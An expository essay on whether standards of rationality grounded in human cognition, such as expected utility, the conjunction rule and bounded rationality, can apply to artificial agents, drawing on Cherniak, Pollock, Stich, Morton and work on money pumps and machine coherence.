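# Can a standard of rationality based on human cognition apply to artificial agents?

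## What a standard of rationality is, and how human and machine cognition differ

People call beliefs, choices and ways of thinking rational when they judge them well founded. In a stricter sense, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, rationality means adherence to a set of norms for justifiable reasoning. Each of these norms is a standard of rationality, a rule for judging whether a belief, choice or way of thinking is rational. A simple example is "Do not believe a contradiction."

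Philosophers, economists and psychologists developed most of these standards with human beings in mind. Some philosophers go further and hold that what counts as rational depends on human abilities, such as how much people can remember, how fast they can reason and which mistakes they can avoid. Artificial agents, computer systems that draw conclusions and choose actions, have different strengths and weaknesses, so it is an open question whether a standard based on human abilities is relevant to them.

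### Expected utility and coherence

The best-known standard for choice is expected utility theory. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares two bets that each either lose €10 or gain €20. In bet A the two outcomes are equally likely, while in bet B the loss has a probability of two thirds. For someone who values every euro equally, A is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5 and B is worth ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0, so a rational agent takes A.

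An outcome's utility need not equal the money won or lost. Someone who minds losing €10 as much as they would enjoy winning €20 might assign those outcomes −20 and 20. Bet A then has an expected utility of 0, no better than staying out, and bet B's falls to about −6.7. The theory allows such a dislike of losing, as long as the person's preferences are consistent with each other.

Coherence is consistency among an agent's own beliefs and preferences. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea is incoherent, however good the drinks are. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet four conditions of coherence, there are utilities under which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, even if it never calculates one. The first two conditions are that the agent can compare any two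 gambles and never ranks them in a circle. The third is that for any gamble ranked between a better and a worse one, some mixture of those two is exactly as good to the agent. The fourth is that mixing two gambles in equal proportion with a third never reverses their order.

A standard of rationality is a norm for choosing, not a description of how people choose. *Reason and Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Faucher, 1999) distinguishes a descriptive project (finding out how people reason), a normative project (finding out how they should reason) and an evaluative project (measuring how far their reasoning meets the norm). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds prescriptive theories, which turn a norm into advice suited to the abilities of whoever has to follow it. For example, Peano's axioms define correct addition for children and adults alike, but they are useless for teaching it,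 and a good lesson for a seven-year-old differs from one for an adult.

### The Linda problem

The best-known example of people violating a norm of rationality comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described an imaginary woman, Linda, as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first. Psychologists call the principle that P(A and B) can never exceed P(B) the conjunction rule, and they call the mistake the conjunction fallacy. The mistake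 is a failure of coherence, because the fault lies in the relation between two judgments and does not depend on what Linda actually does for a living.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that people make this error because they judge by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller. Even when they presented the correct argument alongside the argument from resemblance, 65% of a new group found the latter more convincing. When they asked people to choose which statement to bet on, for $10, 56% still picked the conjunction. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error in a version with rating scales. One participant acknowledged the rule but said they had thought the question only asked for their opinion.

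Later experiments suggest that the rate of the conjunction fallacy depends on how people are tested. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found that mild incentives lowered the rate significantly, and that it fell dramatically when participants could consult one another, especially in groups of three. Wording also affects the rate. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, cite a 1988 experiment that asked how many out of 100 people fitting a description would have each attribute, and only 22% of participants committed the fallacy. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues ran a preregistered replication of a later Linda study with 1,032 participants. The replication record in FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* lists the outcome as mixed, with the fallacy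 reappearing for Linda but not for a second character, James. Anyone who bases a standard on what people can typically manage has to decide which of these conditions is typical.

The Linda answer could be a failure of competence or of performance. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the system of rules a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker says or judges on a given occasion. Samuels and colleagues give the example "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing." The sentence is plausibly grammatical by the rules English speakers know, but it sounds like nonsense because short-term memory cannot cope with the nesting, so rejecting it is an error of performance. In reasoning, the same distinction separates someone who knows the right rule but slips, through tiredness or an overloaded memory, from someone who lacks the rule.

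On the pessimistic reading of the Linda experiments, people lack the conjunction rule and use cruder shortcuts instead. Tversky and Kahneman's own interviews only partly fit that reading, because their untrained participants generally accepted the rule in the abstract but failed to treat it as decisive. Samuels and colleagues also point out a limit to the comparison with language. It makes no sense to ask whether a French speaker's grammar is more correct than a Chinese speaker's, but it does seem to make sense to ask whether one reasoner's rules are better than another's, and answering that requires a standard.

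### What limits excuse

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) challenged economic theory's model of "economic man", who has clear and ample knowledge of his surroundings, a stable ranking of everything he might want, and enough skill in calculation to find the best available option. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed replacing this model with one that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. A creature's top speed restricts what it can sensibly try to do, and Simon treated its limited computing power in the same way, as one of the givens of the problem. On this view, part of what we call the environment may be inside the organism itself.

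In Simon's example, a house seller can set $15,000 as an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, without estimating every offer that might come. Such shortcuts save a great deal of work in chess, where Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ continuations. By looking only for a clearly winning position and ways to force it, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried. This field, now called bounded rationality, studies what it is rational for agents with limited information, time and computing power to do. Bounded optimality, a later idea in the field, means running the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment.

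Philosophers reach a similar conclusion from the ethical principle that ought implies can, which says that nobody is required to do what they are unable to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives the example of Beth, who is standing near Abe while he is pinned under a ten-ton truck. She has no duty to lift the truck, because she can't, but she may well have a duty to phone for help. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak applied similar reasoning to belief. Just 140 logically independent beliefs can be true or false in 2¹⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.4 × 10⁴², and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them all for a contradiction. If ought implies can, it is hard to see how rationality could require anyone to keep all their beliefs consistent.

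The principle that "ought" implies "can" is more plausible for actions than for beliefs. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee, who defend the view that evidence alone settles what a person should believe, argue that some standards apply even when normal humans cannot meet them. For example, a mother may be unable to bring herself to weigh the evidence that her son committed a crime, but many people would still say that she ought to believe him guilty. The word "can" is also ambiguous. It may refer to what this person can do or to what some human being could do in good conditions, so a demand may be achievable in one sense but not the other.

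A species-centred standard settles that ambiguity in favour of the species. It is a standard of rationality whose demands depend on the typical powers and limits of one species, here human beings. An ideal standard, such as full logical consistency, makes no allowance for any agent's cognitive limits. A case that the statistician Leonard Savage raised in 1967 brings out the contrast. Someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from the definition of π, so under the ideal standard only one opinion is acceptable, which is certainty about the correct digit. A person without a computer who treats all ten digits as equally likely falls short. Under a species-centred standard that person has done nothing wrong, because people cannot work out such digits in their heads. (Savage himself remarked that computing the digit would be wasteful if it cost more than the prize.)

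A program offered the same bet might guess even though it could compute the digit in a fraction of a second. It would fail the ideal standard, as the person did, but pass the species-centred standard, read literally, because no typical human would have done better. The second verdict seems wrong. How much this should trouble a defender of the species-centred standard depends partly on how common such cases are.

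### Two cognitive profiles

An agent's cognitive profile is its particular mix of memory, speed, knowledge, reliability and characteristic errors. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of the human profile to limited time, computation and communication. People learn quickly from few examples because life is short and dangerous. They split problems into subgoals because a single brain can't compute a complete plan. They teach and talk because they can't transfer thoughts directly between brains. Griffiths argues that machines need not face any of these constraints. The gap between human and machine cognition is already wide in current large language models, which are programs trained on vast quantities of text.

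George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. Later work suggests the number may be as low as four, although people can hold more by grouping items into meaningful chunks. The nearest counterpart in a language model is the context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). As of late 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for its rival. If every token were a word, a million tokens would be roughly 110 hours of continuous speech at 150 words a minute. A context window is more like an open book than short-term memory, and a model may not make good use of every token in it. Even so, a model's limited capacity is a much weaker excuse for overlooking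 information than a person's. Both models are also limited to about 128,000 tokens of output per request.

The amount of experience differs on a similar scale. Griffiths notes that a person must learn everything from well under a million hours of life. GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens, which would take more than 5,000 years to speak aloud. A million hours of continuous speech would contain about nine billion words, so even that outdated model had over forty times the verbal input that a human life could hold. OpenAI's specifications for GPT-6 Astra give a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026, but no figure for the amount of training text. The comparison somewhat understates what people have to learn from, since on Griffiths's account evolution has already given them something like a round of training before birth.

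People pass on what they have learned slowly, through speech, writing and teaching. Developers can copy what one machine has learned directly into another, or train a single system on experience that many copies gather in parallel. An AI agent can also start other agents, called subagents, and hand them parts of a task, whereas a person who wants help or a second opinion has to find someone else. Anthropic observed Claude Fable 5.2, at its higher settings in a coding product, starting subagents to review its own work.

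Computing power may be the most awkward difference for anyone who wants to fit a standard of rationality to an agent's abilities. A brain has a fixed capacity, whereas GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each let the user choose among five levels of reasoning effort. For a sister model, GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI advises starting at "medium" and going higher if the gain in quality is worth the extra time and tokens. What such a model can do on a given problem therefore depends partly on how much time and how many tokens the user is willing to spend, so the principle that "ought implies can" has no single level of ability to refer to.

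Different cognitive profiles also favour different methods. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the lookup table of shortest solutions is gigantic and has little structure. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet. Those methods are excellent for a human brain, but a machine that had the table would give up most of its advantage by using them.

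Some machines face much the same limits as people, however, so the contrast between human and machine cognition depends on the agent and its task. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe, which has to act on its own with little power and a slow, low-bandwidth link to Earth. Software that must adapt to each new user has to learn from a handful of examples, as people do.

### Three separate questions

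A human-based standard of rationality could "work" for artificial agents in three senses. It could apply to them, so that an agent counts as irrational when it falls short of the standard. It could evaluate them well, so that agents that score higher reason better. Following it could also improve them, by leading them to make better decisions than they otherwise would.

Whether a standard applies to artificial agents, whether it evaluates them well, and whether following it improves their decisions are separate questions, and their answers can differ. A rule that excuses every guess about a remote digit of π might apply to a program and still be worthless for grading programs, because programs that compute quickly and programs that barely compute at all would both pass. People work by subgoals to cope with a small computing budget, and a machine short of time might decide better by doing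 the same, even if nobody would call it irrational for not doing so. A test might rank existing systems well but, once developers train their systems to pass it, produce little beyond skill at the test. The three questions also need different evidence. Whether a standard applies is mainly a matter for philosophical argument. Finding out whether it evaluates well requires checking its marks against how the agents perform elsewhere, and finding out whether it improves them requires comparing the decisions of agents that follow it with those of agents that don't.

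## The view that human powers set the standard

Some philosophers who tie rationality to human beings hold that human limits restrict what rationality can require of anyone who has those limits. Others hold that human judgment supplies the rules of rationality themselves. This difference hardly matters when people judge only each other, but it matters a great deal for machines. A machine cannot be excused by a limit it lacks, whereas rules that come from human judgment could in principle apply to anything that reasons. Most of these philosophers wrote about people and did not discuss machines, so what their views imply for machines is largely a matter of inference.

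### Human limits as a ceiling

Christopher Cherniak, who argued that nobody could check even 140 beliefs for consistency, starts from how people predict one another. *Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak, 1981) illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes wants to find a photograph his opponent has hidden, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", then watches where the opponent runs. The trick works because Holmes can assume that the opponent wants to keep the photograph, believes fire would destroy it, and will act on that belief.

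If only perfectly rational creatures had beliefs, Holmes could not reason this way, because no real opponent is perfectly rational. If creatures could have beliefs without being rational at all, he could not predict anything, because every action would be equally likely. Cherniak concludes that a creature must be minimally rational to have beliefs and desires. It must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that look useful to it, and must get rid of some of its inconsistencies. Someone who lives below a dam and believes both that it will break if it rains and that it is raining can fail to conclude that it will break and still have beliefs. But a creature that never drew any such conclusion would have no beliefs.

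Cherniak distinguishes minimal rationality from reasoning as well as one should, which requires a person to make every inference from their beliefs that is sound, feasible for them and apparently useful given what they want. Most sound inferences are either infeasible or not apparently useful. Deducing "p and p" from p is sound and easy, but someone who spent the day making such deductions while a dam was breaking nearby would be irrational. Nor is anyone irrational for missing a conclusion that would take a human being longer to reach than the universe will last.

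Cherniak argues that every finite creature has limits, even one that could draw on the resources of an entire galaxy until the end of the universe. He defines "feasible" relative to the particular creature, not to human beings, so what is feasible depends on how hard that creature finds various deductions and how its memory works. People easily infer "if not q then not p" from "if p then q". They have more trouble inferring "if everything is F, everything is G" from "there is something such that, if it is F, everything is G". A program that searches for proofs might make both inferences instantly.

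Memory makes a similar difference. Suppose someone believes that trumpet practice angers their landlord, and also believes that they are practising right now. If they are thinking of both beliefs at once, they have little excuse for missing the conclusion. They have a better one if the two beliefs have not come to mind together. Cherniak remarks that it is easy to imagine believers whose memory works differently, and a machine that kept everything it knew in view at once would lose that excuse altogether. His formula therefore covers people and machines alike, but it demands more of whichever is more capable. It yields a species-centred standard only when the creature in question is human. (Whether a given program has beliefs in the first place is a separate matter. Cherniak offers minimal rationality as a necessary condition and leaves open whether it is sufficient.)

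Robert Pasnau (2013), in *Epistemology Idealized*, sets the standard higher, at the best that a human being could achieve. He argues that for most of history philosophers cared less about defining knowledge than about describing the ideal that people might hope to reach, given human powers and the kind of world we live in. Descartes sought human certainty, so he dismissed the worry that something we find certain might look false to God or an angel. Aristotle described a kind of knowledge so demanding that Pasnau finds no complete example of it in Aristotle's own works.

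Pasnau also wants to use the ideal to decide how far ordinary people may fall short of it and still be entitled to their beliefs. He compares this with political philosophy, where theorists describe a just state for people as they are and then ask what we can reasonably demand of actual governments. One of his examples is trust in the senses, where some philosophers think it is enough that our senses are in fact reliable, while others think we also need some access to what makes them reliable. Pasnau suggests that the answer depends partly on what is possible for us. If people cannot establish that their senses are reliable without relying on those same senses, then they should be entitled to trust them without doing so.

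Pasnau says nothing about machines, but his method extends to them naturally, and it gives them a standard of their own. Engineers can test a robot's camera before the robot ever relies on it, and they can store the results where the robot can consult them. Plain trust in the camera might then fall short of the best position open to the robot, even if plain trust is the best a person can do. (The engineers use their own senses to run the test, so this widens the circle and does not break it.)

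### Human know-how as the source of the rules

John Pollock asks where people get the shared judgments that philosophers use to test principles of reasoning. Philosophers usually propose a general principle and then test it on examples. Pollock illustrates this in *Rational Cognition* with the principle that observing an A that is also a B supports the claim that all As are Bs. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to refute it. A thing is grue if it is green and was first examined before the year 2000, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Every green emerald examined before 2000 was therefore also grue, so the principle supported "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". But the first claim implies that any emerald first examined after 2000 would be blue. Everyone agrees that this conclusion is absurd, so the principle is wrong as it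 stands.

Pollock answers with an analogy to grammar. English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, because they know how to speak English and can sense when a sentence departs from that know-how. An expert golfer can likewise feel that a swing has gone wrong. Pollock argues that people know how to reason in the same sense, and that a philosophical intuition is the feeling that a piece of reasoning has departed from this know-how. The rules of rationality describe the know-how, so in Chomsky's terms they are a theory of human competence rather than performance.

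Pollock thinks that much of this know-how is innate, unlike the grammar of English. He cites experiments showing that people find modus ponens natural (from "if p then q" and "p", infer "q") but at first find modus tollens unnatural (from "if p then q" and "not q", infer "not p"), a difference they are unlikely to have learned.

On this account, people are always capable of being rational. A rule that human beings cannot follow is not part of their know-how, so it is not a norm of human rationality. Pollock uses this to reject a common reading of expected utility theory, on which an agent must consider every possible action and pick the best. Nobody can do this, because there are infinitely many possible actions. He keeps such theories only as descriptions of a target, which is what an agent would conclude if it could do all the relevant reasoning.

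In the abstract of *Irrationality and Cognition*, Pollock says that a theory of rationality describes contingent features of a cognitive architecture, meaning the basic organisation of a mind. He treats the "ought" as one of those features, our tendency to want to correct ourselves when we notice that we have broken a rule. A machine with a different architecture would then have different norms, or possibly none. Pollock exempts human vision from rational assessment because we cannot monitor how it works. Someone who sees pink elephants may be ill or drunk, but is not irrational for seeing them. A program that could not monitor how it reached its answers would seem to be exempt for the same reason.

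Pollock favours a theory of concepts that would make it even harder to fault a machine for breaking human rules of reasoning. On this theory, a concept is partly defined by the rules for using it. For example, a thought is about redness partly because the thinker is permitted to infer that a thing that looks red is red, unless there is evidence to the contrary. A machine that used different rules would have a different concept, so it would not be reasoning badly about redness.

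L. Jonathan Cohen (1981), in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, drew a bolder conclusion from the same analogy, that experiments cannot show humans to be irrational. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, sets out Cohen's argument as follows. A theory of how people ought to reason has to rest on intuitions, which are immediate and untutored inclinations to judge that an inference is right or wrong. Theorists look for the simplest principles that fit most of these intuitions. A psychologist who wants to describe people's competence in reasoning has to explain the same intuitions, and simplifies them in the same way. The two theories will therefore contain the same principles, so human competence must match the norm.

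Cohen accepts that people often reason badly, but he counts every such case as a lapse in performance. He says that if psychologists found a different competence, the intuitions it produced would be evidence for revising the norm.

This argument does not settle whose intuitions should count when the reasoner is a machine. If a machine's own inclinations supply its norms, it has the same immunity as people. No experiment could then show that its competence was irrational, even if its developers had trained it to approve of the conjunction fallacy, so the standard would be useless for grading machines. If human intuitions supply the norms for everyone, people can grade machines, and a machine's competence can be at fault in a way that, according to Cohen, human competence never can. But human competence then seems to be immune only because the norms come from human intuitions.

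### Would human errors become correct?

Stich objects that Cohen assumes all people have the same competence in reasoning. Nobody assumes this about language. A French speaker's linguistic competence differs radically from a Korean speaker's, and even an Oxford don's differs somewhat from a Shetland crofter's. Stich finds only one reason in Cohen to expect reasoning to be uniform, a brief suggestion that it may be innate. Whether people share one competence is an empirical question, and Stich thinks the experiments make it very plausible that individuals differ substantially. If he is right, Cohen's method produces several norms and gives no way to choose between them.

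Cohen could say that each person's competence is right for that person. Then even a stupid inference would be acceptable if it accorded with the competence of the person who made it. He could instead take the majority's competence as the standard, but Stich doubts that there is a majority competence, and denies that it would have to be correct if there were. His example is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A pupil with the top mark in one test will probably do a little less well in the next. Most people very likely ignore this when they estimate probabilities, and the natural conclusion is that they, rather than statisticians, are wrong. Under a majority standard, however, a program that allowed for regression would be mistaken.

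Pollock replies that people do know the right rules, and that they show it by recognising their mistakes. His test case is the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. In one version, participants see four envelopes with a letter or a number showing, and have to say which ones to turn over to find out whether every envelope with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is the vowel and the odd number. In a version with circles in place of letters and numbers, only five of 128 university students got it right. According to Pollock, people see where they went wrong once someone explains the problem, which they could not do if they lacked the know-how.

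The evidence Stich reports is more mixed. When experimenters uncovered a card that broke the rule, many participants agreed that it did but still insisted that they had not needed to see it. Tversky and Kahneman likewise found that most of one group preferred the argument from resemblance even when shown the correct argument. And someone who accepts an explanation may have only just learned the rule from it. But when the rule was that a sealed envelope must carry a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 participants chose correctly. People seem to have something like the right rule in familiar settings but have trouble applying it elsewhere.

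Another defence is that true beliefs help creatures survive, so natural selection should have given humans sound ways of reasoning. Stich answers with experiments in which rats ate food with a distinctive flavour and then received enough radiation to make them sick. The rats avoided the flavour from then on, even when up to 12 hours had passed between the meal and the radiation. Stich suspects that most illnesses in wild rats are not caused by distinctively flavoured food, in which case most of the aversions they acquire this way are mistaken. Natural selection could still favour the habit, because skipping a harmless food does far less harm than eating a poisonous one. Hitchcock (1999), in *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality*, adds that the defence is circular, because biologists relied on the very norms of reasoning it is meant to support when they developed and justified the theory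 of evolution.

Stich's own repair is to give more weight to the judgment of experts. In practice, we don't excuse bad reasoning just because most people would reason the same way, but we do listen when experts in the relevant kind of reasoning reject it. This repair explains how most people can be wrong about regression. It also ties the standard less closely to humans, since it works just as well if some of the experts are machines. Its weak point is the definition of "expert". If experts are simply those who reason well, we need to know what good reasoning is before we can identify them.

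Stich's objection has much less force against views that appeal to human limits, because these views excuse people only from what they cannot do. Samuels and colleagues point out that people can clearly obey the conjunction rule in the Linda problem. The usual answer is therefore still an error, even if rationality demands only what people are able to do. Cherniak can likewise say that someone who forgetfully misses an obvious and useful inference still has beliefs but has not reasoned as they should.

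### Standards for agents of any design

Pollock came to find the purely human concept of rationality too narrow. He imagines an artificial agent that thinks exactly as people do, except that modus tollens is built into it from the start. Its reasoning would not quite conform to human norms, yet nobody would call it irrational. He therefore adds a second concept, generic rationality, meant to apply to any agent.

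Under generic rationality, thinking is a solution to the problem of designing an agent that forms beliefs about its surroundings, likes or dislikes what it finds, and acts to make the world more to its liking. Evolution found one solution, and engineers might find others. How good a solution is depends on what the agent is for. An animal's design goal might be survival or, more accurately, passing on its genes, but a kamikaze robot has neither goal. Pollock concludes that no single goal is privileged, but he notices that the same abilities help with very different goals. An agent in a complex and unfriendly environment will probably do better if it can represent the world in a sophisticated way, plan far ahead, and reason both deductively and defeasibly (drawing conclusions that it will withdraw if new evidence counts against them). These abilities belong to rationality in general, while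 some details of human thinking are arbitrary.

Hitchcock thinks this second concept lets Pollock avoid a serious difficulty. If norms merely describe how human reasoning works, then "a rational agent should give up one of two contradictory beliefs" has the same standing as "a car should turn left when the driver turns the wheel to the left". We can't judge from either statement whether the design is good. Human reasoning might contain useless leftovers, as the human body contains an appendix. We can criticise the design once we ask what problem it solves.

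Defending human rules by how well they do a job undermines the species-centred view, however, because it makes human beings an example to learn from rather than the standard. Pollock thought they were a very good example because, when he wrote, they were the only existing system that could perform most sophisticated cognitive tasks. That reason for copying people gets weaker as machines learn to do more of these tasks in their own way.

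Pollock tried to put his theory into practice by designing OSCAR, an architecture for an artificial rational agent. In his later work on decision-making, he asks how an agent with limited memory and computing power should choose. He has the agent evaluate whole plans, because the value of one action often depends on which others go with it. The agent must also allow for the chance that it will fail to carry out a plan.

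The philosopher Adam Morton objected that planning around one's own limits can be harder than ideal reasoning. To choose a paperback at an airport, Pollock's agent should apparently fit each book into a plan of several connected actions, then compare those plans against the outline of a large part of its life. Dropping the assumption of unlimited capacity has made the procedure more complicated. A method that saves time and memory may also be so intricate that people make more mistakes when they use it. In that case, people should not try to follow it, even if it works well for someone who follows it perfectly. Morton granted that Pollock argues at each stage that the burden is manageable, and that Pollock's agents hold their long-term plans loosely.

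How strong this objection is depends on the agent. A program that can carry out a long procedure without error might do well to follow Pollock's method, even if it is bad advice for people. A language model that loses its place in long calculations is more like a person in this respect.

Of the views considered here, Morton's is the most closely tied to human beings. In *Human bounds*, Morton (2010) argues that an account of bounded rationality has to draw on detailed facts about how human beings fail. He proposes desiderata, which are situations that limited agents can hope to achieve, and the corresponding virtues of achieving them. He offers these in place of rules that define a good response to each limitation, or a watered-down version of a formal theory of optimal behaviour.

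Morton's reason, according to his summary of *Bounded Thinking*, is that problems are hard in too many ways, and people solve them in too many ways, for anyone to grasp all the connections and regulate their thinking accordingly. Often we cannot tell in advance how hard a problem is. Some helpful virtues sound like vices. For example, it can be right to ignore new evidence when following it up would only distract us. People also cope by shaping one another's thinking, and Morton holds that the conventional norms of thinking are really norms for how we should encourage each other to think.

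Morton's account is based on how humans fail, so it can't tell us much about a machine that fails in other ways until someone has studied how that machine goes wrong. Such a study would produce a separate list of virtues, which might partly overlap with ours. Knowing when to stop working on a problem would probably appear on both lists, while resisting tiredness would appear only on ours. Such a list would be hard to turn into a test, because whether it is wise to ignore a piece of evidence depends so much on the occasion. It might still help developers improve a machine, much as a teacher can help a pupil improve without a formula for grading them.

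### Does AI research already use a human benchmark?

Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* that AI researchers already apply a human standard to machines. They say that calling a system rational means comparing it with a benchmark, and they give several reasons why that benchmark tends to be human. People fear machines that behave unpredictably, and they cannot work well with machines they do not understand. Human reasoning is also the only commonly acknowledged example of rationality. Finally, since Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to test machines by whether their conversation could pass for a person's, many researchers have included likeness to human beings in what they mean by artificial intelligence.

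People fall short of ideal standards, as the selection task shows, so a machine that met them would not be much like a person and would almost certainly fail Turing's test. Besold and Uckelman think it would also fall into the "uncanny valley", the roboticist Masahiro Mori's name for the revulsion people feel at robots that are almost but not quite lifelike. They conclude that the norm for machines comes from a description of how people actually think, and that we want a machine "to reason as we do rather than as we ought."

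Taken literally, this view places a program that always solved the selection task further from the benchmark than one that made the usual mistake, since 123 of the 128 students failed the task. Users are unlikely to prefer the mistake, and if they find the correct answer puzzling, the program can explain it. Wanting machines we can understand is a good reason to make them explain themselves clearly, but not to make them share our errors. The appeal to the uncanny valley is also weak, because Mori was writing about how robots look, and Besold and Uckelman themselves note that the evidence for the effect is inconsistent.

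Much AI work never aimed at human-like thought. Besold and Uckelman mention machine translation based on statistics or neural networks, which researchers developed without a model of human thinking. They set aside the pocket calculator as neither rational nor intelligent, since all we care about is that its answers are correct. They admit that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reasoner, is a harder case, because it is explicitly a model of a rational agent and is designed to avoid the flaws in human reasoning.

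Many AI researchers define a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility. Like AIXI, this definition does not mention human beings. Besold and Uckelman reply that utility maximisation is the wrong account of rationality. They argue that it becomes an ethical standard once we use it to judge whether someone has acted well, and that nobody could then act rationally but unethically. But an agent's utilities measure what that agent values, which need not be good. A burglar who plans a theft to maximise his own expected utility may be rational and still act wrongly. Utility maximisation therefore keeps rational action distinct from ethical action, and AI still has a widely used norm that does not rest on a description of human reasoning.

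The argument works better for systems that need to resemble people, such as programs that model human cognition or robots that have to cooperate with their users. Besold and Uckelman also concede that researchers don't in principle have to define artificial intelligence by its likeness to ours, and that some may be aiming at abilities beyond human ones. Large language models are hard to classify here. They learn from text that people wrote, so they can pick up human habits of reasoning even if nobody intends it. But when developers train a model to solve mathematical problems, they reward the correct answer, even if most people would get it wrong.

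## The view that one standard holds for every agent

On the universal view, the basic standards of rationality don't depend on how people think. The same is true of the standard developers use when they reward a model for correct answers to mathematical problems. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, whether a person or a program holds them, and the conjunction rule follows from the mathematics of probability without any premise about human beings. People and machines may differ in how close they can get to these standards, but the standards apply to both.

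A theorem of logic or probability doesn't by itself establish how anyone should think. Someone can accept the conjunction rule as mathematics and still ask why their opinions about Linda should obey it. The usual answer is that incoherent agents can end up worse off by their own standards, whatever they want and however their minds work.

### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It has A and $10, and it will pay $1 for any swap to something it prefers. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent accepts all three offers, so it has A again but is $3 poorer. After three rounds it has $1 left. Philosophers call this a money pump, and Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the argument to a paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. The example does not depend on what the agent is made of, how much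 it remembers or how fast it thinks.

Incoherent beliefs can also lead to a sure loss. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 50% chance that she is a feminist bank teller. They should be willing to buy a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if she is a feminist bank teller, and to sell a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if she is a bank teller. If they make both trades with a bookmaker, they start 20 cents behind. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, the two payouts cancel out. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, the person also owes the bookmaker $1. If she is not a bank teller, neither ticket pays. The person therefore loses at least 20 cents in every case. This set of bets is called a Dutch book.

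Someone can have circular preferences without being careless. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a person choosing between cups of coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. They can't taste a one-lump difference, so to limit their sugar intake, they prefer one lump to two and two to three. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer the sweeter cup. This circle results from a limit of human taste, so a machine with an accurate sugar sensor might avoid it. But a money pump would work just as well on a machine that had circular preferences for some other reason.

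An agent that foresees the whole series of offers can avoid the simple pump. It knows that if it takes B, it will then pay to swap B for A and end up with A and less money, which it likes less than C. So it accepts C, declines B and loses nothing.

Gustafsson answers with a different series of offers, which works on agents that look ahead. The agent again starts with A. It can first pay a small fee to keep A and end the trading. If it declines, it can swap A for B, and if it declines that too, it can swap A for C. It would accept the last offer because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus the fee. The agent prefers A to B even after a small fee, so it pays, although it could have kept A for free by declining every offer. In a longer version, the agent pays over $1,000,000.

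A resolute agent could decide at the start to decline every offer and then stick to that plan. Developers might find it easier to build such resolve into a program than people do to summon it. But at the last offer the agent would have to turn down C while still preferring it to A. Gustafsson rejects this strategy on the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still open. A defender of resolve can reject that principle, but the agent still avoids the loss only by ignoring one of its circular preferences, which hardly counts in favour of having them.

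### Will capable machines become coherent?

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro predicted that self-improving AI systems would come to approximate rational economic behaviour. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person drives around in circles, wasting time and energy, even if nobody is trying to exploit them. Any competitors have a reason to look for such weaknesses, so both markets and natural selection push agents towards coherence.

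Competitive pressure only affects weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. An AI that could inspect and rewrite its own program could look for every possible weakness, and Omohundro argues that it would have a reason to remove each one unless the repair would use too many resources. At the limit of this process, it would behave as an expected-utility maximiser.

Cherniak's calculation about 140 beliefs suggests that no machine could in practice check all its beliefs for consistency by going through every combination. Machines may therefore remove the harmful and easily found inconsistencies and leave many others. Another objection, in *AI prediction case study 5*, is that human beings are intelligent but are certainly not expected-utility maximisers, and don't often try to become more rational. People can't rewrite their own brains, which weakens this objection, but their example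 does show that intelligence alone doesn't produce coherence.

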